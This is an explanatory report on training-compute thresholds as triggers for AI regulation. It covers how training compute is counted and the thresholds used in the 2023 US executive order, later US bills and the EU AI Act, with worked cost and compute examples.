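# Training-compute thresholds as triggers for AI regulation

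## What a training-compute threshold is and why it was proposed

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law or regulation. If a developer uses more operations than this to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the developer takes on extra duties or the model enters a special legal category. The duties vary by law and can include telling a government about the model, testing it for dangerous abilities and protecting it against theft. President Joe Biden set a threshold of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in an executive order of October 2023, which President Donald Trump revoked on entering office. California uses the same figure. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

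Lawmakers took up training-compute thresholds because they wanted to regulate a small number of very capable models without burdening everyone else who builds AI. A model's danger cannot be measured directly, but the operations used to train it can be counted. The count is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what regulators care about, and most of the dispute over thresholds is about how well it tracks danger.

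### What the number counts

Today's AI models are very large collections of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer passes data through the model, compares the model's predictions with the data, and adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. Every pass takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation (FLOP), after the way computers store numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

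FLOP/s is a speed: the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP/s would then be the reading on the speedometer. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip. At its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, a week of work comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a five-hundred-thousandth of the American line. Developers therefore link thousands of chips together, and the total for a run is:

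training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of the peak achieved × time

Suppose a developer has 25,000 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and gets 40% of that peak in practice because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. The chips together perform 25,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second. Reaching 10^26 operations takes five million seconds, or about 58 days, and reaching 10^25 takes just under six days. A developer with half the chips takes twice as long to reach the same totals, so the figure describes the model regardless of how many chips trained it.

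The 58-day run uses about 35 million chip-hours, which would cost about $62 million at $1.80 an hour. Heim and Koessler assume this rate for renting an Nvidia H100, and estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million. They call the rate optimistic, and their estimates leave out salaries and every experiment before the final run.

Developers use compute at several stages. Pre-training is the long first run, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text and other data. Post-training includes fine-tuning on smaller sets of examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. Inference is the use of the finished model. A single answer takes very little compute, but a popular model's answers can together take far more than its training did.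 A training threshold leaves out that use, although the distinction is complicated by developers also running finished models to write training data for new ones.

### Scaling laws

Nobody would regulate by operation count if the count told them nothing about the model. The reason to think it does comes from scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and measuring their error. The error in question, called loss, is a score for how badly a model predicts data, such as the next word of a text it has not seen. In a common form,

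L(C) = L_min + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, L_min is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Ten times the compute shrinks the removable part of the error by the same factor, 10^(−b), wherever one starts, provided that the developer increases the data and the number of parameters in step. Loss is a technical score, though, and lawmakers care about what a model can do. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on practical tasks, but particular skills can improve in jumps. The further bet that more compute will keep producing more capable models goes by the name of the scaling hypothesis.

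### The proposals of 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, Harvard, March 2023) proposed an early scheme for governments to check that nobody, at home or in a rival country, was training large models in breach of agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Data-centre chips would occasionally save a copy of the parameters they were working on, and developers would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would sample chips and check the saved copies against the record, while chip-producing countries kept track of where the chips went. Total training compute came first on Shavit's list of things an inspector could verify this way, ahead of the type of data and the model's scores on agreed tests. A government could use such facts to require developers to report large runs or seek approval for them. Shavit's sample rule had an X in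 place of a number. He thought scaling laws could not yet reliably predict what a model would be able to do, so he left finding a principled way to set X to future research.

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Senator Jon Ossoff asked him how a law should define its scope. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman answered that a compute threshold would be the easiest way, though he was not sure it was the best, and that the threshold might have to go up or down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which would be harder to write but, in his view, more accurate. Pressed for examples, he named a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and one that could help create novel biological agents.

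Six days later, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international version of the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect and audit any effort above a threshold in capability "or resources like compute", with no licences or audits for anyone well below it. Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month in a policy paper, *Governing AI*. It described compute as "one tractable proxy" for capability, but one that was already imperfect and unlikely to last as algorithms improved. The company suggested starting with a compute threshold and moving to a capability threshold "in short order". That September, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) backed a licensing plan from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley.

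Neither company offered a number. Both also had an interest in the outcome, since licensing can entrench the firms that already hold licences.

The figure of 10^26 FLOP came from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a July 2023 paper by 24 authors at universities, research institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, some of whom did not endorse every claim in it. The paper proposed rules for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Some of these rules would apply during development, but there was no reliable way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous, so a workable definition had to rest on what goes into a model. As one option, the paper suggested treating any general model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as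 potentially dangerous. This threshold would be simple and objective, developers could apply it before training, and anyone able to pay for that much compute could probably pay for compliance too.

Anderljung and colleagues also used the same figure, 10^26, as the upper limit of an exemption. They estimated that this much compute alone would cost nearly $100 million or more, and small and academic developers using less could be certain that the rules did not apply to them. They made no definite recommendation and acknowledged weaknesses in the threshold. Better algorithms would allow increasingly capable models under a fixed threshold, so they suggested a formula that would lower it over time, much as statutes adjust sums of money for inflation. Someone might also release a model just under the threshold for others to train further, so they suggested light requirements for releasing models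 one or two orders of magnitude below it.

Three months later, Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The general threshold matches the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but because 10^26 is a round number, the match is weak evidence that the order took it from the paper. Heim and Koessler describe the order's thresholds as aimed at future models. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold.

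State Senator Scott Wiener also used 10^26 in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. According to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (September 2024), his reason was that the figure excluded models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm, since testers had already examined the publicly released ones for highly hazardous capabilities. The case for 10^26 therefore rested on the safety record of models below the threshold, and nobody had shown that danger began at that level.

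It is less clear who chose the European number and how they calculated it. The AI Act's strictest category for general models covers those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler infer that legislators meant to catch models already at the frontier. In mid-2024, a threshold of 10^25 caught such models. Inflection AI's Inflection-2 was officially above it, and outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra there too.

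### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case for a compute threshold runs as follows.

1. Developers and regulators can measure training compute, and a developer knows the figure before the model exists.
2. Compute tracks capability: more operations generally produce a more capable model.
3. Capability tracks risk: a more capable general model can do, or help people do, more serious harm.
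4. Lawmakers can choose a sensible number and keep it current.
5. Firms cannot cheaply stay under the line while still building the models they want.
6. The duties above the line suit a rough measure.

The advocates were not equally confident in all six premises. Altman and Microsoft both expected trouble with premise 4, and *Frontier AI Regulation* raises difficulties for premises 4 and 5. Heim and Koessler rely heavily on premise 6. They call compute a "very crude" proxy for risk and defend it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. In practice, premise 1 comes before the others, because no one can apply the law unless someone can establish the compute count.

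### Can developers measure compute, and in advance?

Heim and Koessler list six features that make compute useful as a trigger. It indicates risk, it is easy to measure, and a developer cannot reduce it without losing capability. It is also available before training, outsiders can check it, and it is proportional to cost, so the burden falls on rich developers. Heim and Koessler then rated compute and ten other possible triggers against these features, and the table gives their ratings for eight of the eleven. "Effective compute" means training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

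| Trigger | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training? | Open to outside checking | Correlation with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No | Medium | Medium to high |
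| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |
| Actual harm | High | Low | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |

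The ratings are the two researchers' own judgement, which they call a first pass, and other people would change some of them, but the pattern is still informative. Compute alone gets the best mark in every column except correlation with risk, where it is middling and several other metrics score higher. The case for it rests on convenience, which matters a good deal for a legal trigger. The law firm Cravath (2026) argues from the perspective of regulated companies that, where a law covers only some models, a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and chill innovation. It also warns that a bright line still needs a carefully chosen metric.

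A developer can generally tell before training whether a run will cross the threshold, because it can calculate the operations needed from the model's design and the amount of data. It has good reason to do so when the run costs tens of millions of dollars. But the run may change after it is planned. In the worked example, the chips perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day, so a run planned to stop at 9.5 × 10^25 would cross 10^26 if it continued for three extra days. A developer that close to the threshold has to track the total during training.

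Outside checking is less exact than "high" suggests. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long without seeing the customer's data or design. But the share of peak speed the customer achieved affects the total as much as the number of chips does. Someone who saw only 25,000 chips running for 58 days could conclude that the run used at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times the true figure. Shavit proposed his saved copies and training records to close gaps of this kind. He conceded that hundreds of thousands of specialised chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features, and that this limited how small a run inspectors could detect.

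The harder disagreement is over what to count in the total. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, no agreed standard exists, and published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act's preamble, instead adds up the computation used in all activities meant to enhance the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produces for use in training, so under the recital some inference counts as training.

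Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, for three reasons. Researchers fitted the scaling laws to pre-training compute, so a cumulative total has no comparable evidence behind it. Fine-tuning also uses little compute, usually around 1% of the pre-training amount and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model at 200%. And many firms repeatedly adapt the same model, so measuring each version would be a heavy burden.

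The second reason has weakened the most. Leading developers were roughly quadrupling their pre-training compute each year, so an error of 14% equaled about five weeks of growth, which hardly matters for a rough measure. But the percentages describe models from before mid-2024, and developers can use as much compute for reinforcement learning as they choose. If post-training compute equaled pre-training compute, leaving it out would halve the count, equivalent to six months of growth. The first reason can also support the opposite conclusion. Heim and Koessler accept that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, and they ask regulators to allow for this when setting the threshold. SB 1047 partly addressed the third reason by treating a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning itself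 took more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

It is also unclear whether a compute count should include failed and experimental runs. Developers make many trial runs before the final one, and they discard some large runs that go wrong. These runs do not shape the finished parameters, so a count can reasonably exclude them if it is meant to indicate the model's capability, but it should include them if it is meant to indicate the developer's resources. The recital's wording alone does not settle the question, since a discarded run was also an activity meant to improve the model.

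These choices can determine whether a threshold covers a model. For example, a developer might use 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for generating synthetic data and 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Under a threshold of 10^26, the model is 30% below the line if the law counts only pre-training and 10% above it if the law counts everything. Both totals are sound measurements that the developer can forecast. However, published estimates usually leave out some of this compute, so a regulator who counts cumulatively has to ask the developer for the rest.

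## A threshold that triggers a duty to report: the 2023 US order and federal proposals since

In 2023 no American law required developers to tell the government how much compute they had used. To require such reports without a vote in Congress, President Biden's order that year relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute of 1950 that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The act lets the government demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey defence suppliers. This legal basis helps explain why crossing the order's compute thresholds triggered only a duty to report.

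### What Executive Order 14110 required

Section 4.2 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The definition of these models was mostly about capability. It covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Helping non-experts to make biological weapons was one example. A company cannot know in advance whether a planned model will fit that description. The order therefore directed Commerce to write technical conditions and keep them up to date, and it supplied numbers to use in the meantime:

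- for any model, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training;
- for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of proteins or DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
- for a computing cluster, a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with connections between machines faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, was a thousand times lower than the general one. A training run of that size costs about $70,000 at the chip-rental price Heim and Koessler assume, so a university laboratory could cross the threshold. Whether it tracks danger any better than the general threshold is disputed.

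The cluster threshold measured operations per second, while the other two measured total operations. A company would reach it with 50,000 chips that each had a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak, that cluster would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Whoever acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if nobody had yet trained anything on it. The government could thus learn where someone might carry out a training run above 10^26 operations before the run began.

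Developers of models above the thresholds had to disclose more, and on an ongoing basis. They had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, the parameters of the finished model, and what they did to protect the weights. Theft was a central worry because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Finally, developers had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report any testing they had already done on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

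The order did not require a company to get a licence to train a model above the threshold or approval to release one, and it set no test score that a model had to reach. A developer whose tests went badly could report the results, describe its precautions and release the model the next day. The order did not make the reports public. Because the duties were so light, misjudging a model near the threshold would have had little effect. The developer of a harmless model above it would have had to file some paperwork, and a dangerous model below it would have escaped only the reporting requirement.

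### Fifteen months of reporting

The White House announced on 29 January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report to the Commerce Department, including their safety test results. That year the department's Bureau of Industry and Security also ran a pilot survey of companies. The government published neither the reports nor the survey responses, and the Act generally protects confidential business information collected under it. Republican critics objected that Congress had written the Act for wartime production and that Biden was using it to regulate a technology.

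On 11 September 2024, the bureau proposed a rule that would have required American companies to notify it every quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same duty would also have applied to clusters above 10^20 operations per second, though the bureau raised the networking condition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. A company that notified the bureau would have received a list of questions and had 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds. It never issued a final rule.

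The public record therefore shows that companies had to report, but little about what they reported. No model had been officially reported above the general threshold by July 2024, but the government may still have received reports, because companies also had to report planned runs. At least one American model, EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, exceeded the biological threshold while the order was in force. It was announced in June 2024 and used about 10^24 operations. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3 among the first general models above 10^26 operations, but it was released in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order on 20 January. While in force, the general threshold probably served as a way to learn about companies' plans and computing clusters, with few or no finished models above it.

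Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a replacement order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January. It directed his advisers and the heads of agencies to immediately review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Executive Order 14110. The proposed reporting rule no longer had a presidential mandate, and Commerce did not pursue it further.

### The same number as an export control

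In its last week in office, the Biden administration attached a much heavier consequence than reporting to the 10^26 threshold. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that Commerce published on 15 January 2025, added the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations to the list of controlled goods and technologies. Exporting them would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule did not cover open-weight models, since anyone can download them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so a controlled model could become exempt as open models improved.

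This was a licensing requirement, which the 2023 order had avoided, but it applied only to sending weights abroad and not to domestic training or release. A wrong classification would have mattered far more than under the order, because a company whose model was wrongly placed above the threshold might have been unable to put it on servers in another country. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

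The Trump administration later chose a different trigger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 (2026) called for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a system's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Officials had until 1 August 2026 to define the term. Such a test measures the danger more directly than an operation count does, but a developer has to build the model first and, because the benchmark is classified, has no public number to plan around.

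### The FRONTIER Act: compute first, then company size

Members of Congress have continued to propose compute thresholds. S. 2938, a Senate bill of September 2025, would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and, as summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, would create a mandatory testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would forbid anyone to deploy such a system without complying, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Under the 2023 order, crossing the same threshold triggered a duty to report rather than a restriction on release.

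The bipartisan bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adds a second kind of threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, developed it from a wider discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one.

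The bill specifies what to count in more detail than the 2023 order did. Its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data. A developer that uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations in all, including 1.5 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, would stay just under the threshold, because the stages the bill names add up to 9.5 × 10^25. But the bill uses the word "includes", so a regulator could argue that the list is not complete. It is also unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must add the first developer's operations to its own.

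Compute alone brings a company only into the lowest of three tiers. The two higher tiers depend on money, counted across the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the duties for each tier, which also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Condition | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
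| Large frontier developer | Also has gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly independent audit; register with Commerce; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has gross revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, that can see unredacted records at any time |

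A company has to meet both financial conditions to move up a tier. A young laboratory that has spent $3 billion on research and sold $20 million of services would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its model. It would have to publish a transparency report but would not need a risk plan or an audit. This rule protects companies with little income from the cost of compliance, but it rests on the assumption that they are also unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That assumption is weak for a laboratory that is funded by investment and has not sold anything yet.

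The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, or the model's use, regardless of the company's size, after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident with certain causes, such as a model helping with weapons or evading control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The compute threshold determines which models the Secretary may act against, while the decision to act depends on evidence about the particular model. The power would not cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

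Under the bill, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although these would usually point to a lower threshold. If 10^26 turned out to be too high, Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

States could do little to fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new requirements on AI developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The summary from Trahan's office lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of this ban.

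Three Republicans and three Democrats originally sponsored the bill. By early September, it had only been referred to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee session to amend the bill and for new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A revised version followed in November, but the figures here come from the July text. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

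### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: a pause above 10^25

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more restrictive bill on 23 September 2026. Only one of its two prohibitions uses a compute threshold. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines "advanced AI systems" as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Work on them would stop immediately and resume only after a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Any company that built or sold such systems would then need a charter from the department. Anthropic has also proposed a 10^25 threshold in its own draft bill.

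The definition, as Stan reports it, has no condition on company size. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, so the pause would reach companies far smaller than those in the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers. It would also stop work on models comparable in training compute to models already at the frontier in 2024. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The compute threshold determines which systems would be paused.

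The permanent ban depends on a system's capabilities. An early outline by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave no compute figure. It described superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill as introduced narrows the first part of this definition to systems that exceed human performance and adds six "precursor" traits, including a system's ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

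The bill's list of banned traits may matter more than its compute threshold. According to the libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. One of them is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. Taken literally, the bill would permanently outlaw current frontier models, and the pause and the charter would have little left to apply to. It would also outlaw a small model with a listed trait, however little compute its developer had used. Reason opposes the bill, but its argument rests on the bill's wording and the sponsors' description of today's models. If the sponsors replied that they intended something narrower,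 that would not bind a court.

Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law. By November Casar was describing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support that bill.

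## A threshold that creates a presumption: the EU AI Act's 10^25

The EU AI Act uses the same figure as the pause that Sanders and Casar proposed, but a company that crosses 10^25 operations in Europe can keep training and selling its model. Crossing the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that the model is among the most capable of its time. The presumption holds, and the developer has extra duties, until the developer persuades the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that its model is an exception. The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office.

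### How a model enters the category

The Act calls its upper category "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also belongs if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that. Under the article's next paragraph, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 operations.

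Legally, then, compute is only evidence of capability, and the capability standard changes as the best models improve. A model that matched the best of 2024 may be ordinary in 2027. The threshold changes only when the Commission amends it, which Article 51 requires when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do so through a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers the legislators gave it, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, whereas the official in the FRONTIER Act could only raise it. It can also add benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do.

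For now, the compute threshold matters more in practice than the wording of the Act suggests. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, and a very efficiently trained model could have them at 5 × 10^24 operations. But the Commission has said in its published answers to common questions that it does not expect developers of models trained with less than 10^25 operations to notify it or follow the safety duties unless it has designated their model.

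### Where the figure came from

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its uses and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted for duties on every developer of a foundation model, large or small. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. In December 2023, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on two tiers, with documentation duties for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for those with systemic risk.

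How the legislators got from two tiers to 10^25 is harder to establish. The recitals call the figure an initial threshold and do not derive it from any estimate of danger. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. That purpose fits Heim and Koessler's inference that the legislators were aiming at models already at the frontier, and it ties the figure to the technology of one particular year.

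### What the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer most of the practical questions that the Act leaves open for developers. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A developer first has to know whether its model is general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters, the size that one of the Act's recitals gives as a sign of generality. An earlier draft suggested 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised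 the figure after deciding that some of its reference models, which universities and non-profit groups had built for research, were unrepresentative. The criterion is only indicative. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it performs a single task.

For the 10^25 line, a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples on both sides:

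| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| All compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, in pre-training or later | Testing, including red-team tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier model whose parameters the developer merged in or started from | Training a stronger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
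| | Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning |

This settles most of the doubt the recital left about failed runs. The exclusion of parent models is more troublesome. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, 10^24 to generate training examples with it, and 6 × 10^24 to train a smaller model on those examples. The smaller model's total is 7 × 10^24, so the presumption does not apply to it, although it learned from a model trained with twenty times the threshold. The Commission would have to notice the smaller model and designate it.

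Developers may estimate the total from their chips, with the formula given earlier in this report, or from the model's design. For many language models the second method is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes per token, about two for the model's prediction and about four for working out the correction during training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. However, the guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. Even a good-faith estimate of about 7.7 × 10^24 or more could belong to a model that is over the threshold.

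Training compute added after release also counts toward the threshold. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as a single model, even if the versions have different names. A model released at 8 × 10^24 operations therefore exceeds the threshold if its developer later adds 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The same rule can help developers, because models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027, and a new version built on an old pre-training run may still qualify for that delay.

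### Notifying the Commission and arguing for an exception

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold or after the developer learns that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). Under the guidelines, the developer should estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. The early estimate matters because the 25,000-chip cluster in the first section's example would reach 10^25 operations in less than six days. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold still has to monitor its total.

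The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which the developer must prove with benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, with forecasts from scaling laws. The Commission also advises the developer to describe the model's design, its training data and the tools it is expected to use. The Commission considers whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question and how far above 10^25 the model is. A developer whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations and trails the leaders by a wide margin on most tests has a plausible case, but a developer at 2 × 10^26 would have a hard time rebutting the presumption.

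A developer cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests or strong security for its weights. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still presents the risk, and that developers of models in this category have a duty to reduce it.

Filing the arguments does not suspend any duties. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. If it intends to refuse, it must first send the developer a draft decision and hear its response. Article 52 sets no deadline for deciding, so a developer with a good case may have to do much of the work it is trying to avoid. This makes the exception less useful for a model with a short commercial life. Even after an acceptance, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model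 later.

### Designation below the line

Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, so developers can't rely on staying below the threshold to avoid that classification. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests (including how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use), and the model's reach among business and other users.

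The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a body of up to 60 independent experts. The panel's members took up their posts only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so for the rules' first ten months the Commission had to find models to designate without the panel's help. The developer of a designated model takes on the duties when it learns of the decision and can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

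If a developer fails to notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, the Commission can place the model in the category anyway, with duties that date back to the crossing, and can fine the developer.

### Fine-tuning a model that is already above the line

Many companies modify models that others trained. The Commission did not want every such company to take on the duties of a frontier laboratory, so its guidelines treat a company as the modified model's "provider" (the Act's word for the party responsible) only if the modification is significant. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is in the systemic-risk category.

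A software company might, for example, download an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is 2 × 10^25. The costs below use the chip-rental rate that Heim and Koessler assume.

| The company's own training | Approximate cost | Original figure | Line that applies | Is the company the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 | $140,000 | Known | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| 5 × 10^24 | $3.5 million | Known | 2 × 10^25 | No |
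| 5 × 10^24 | $3.5 million | Unknown, and impossible to estimate | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
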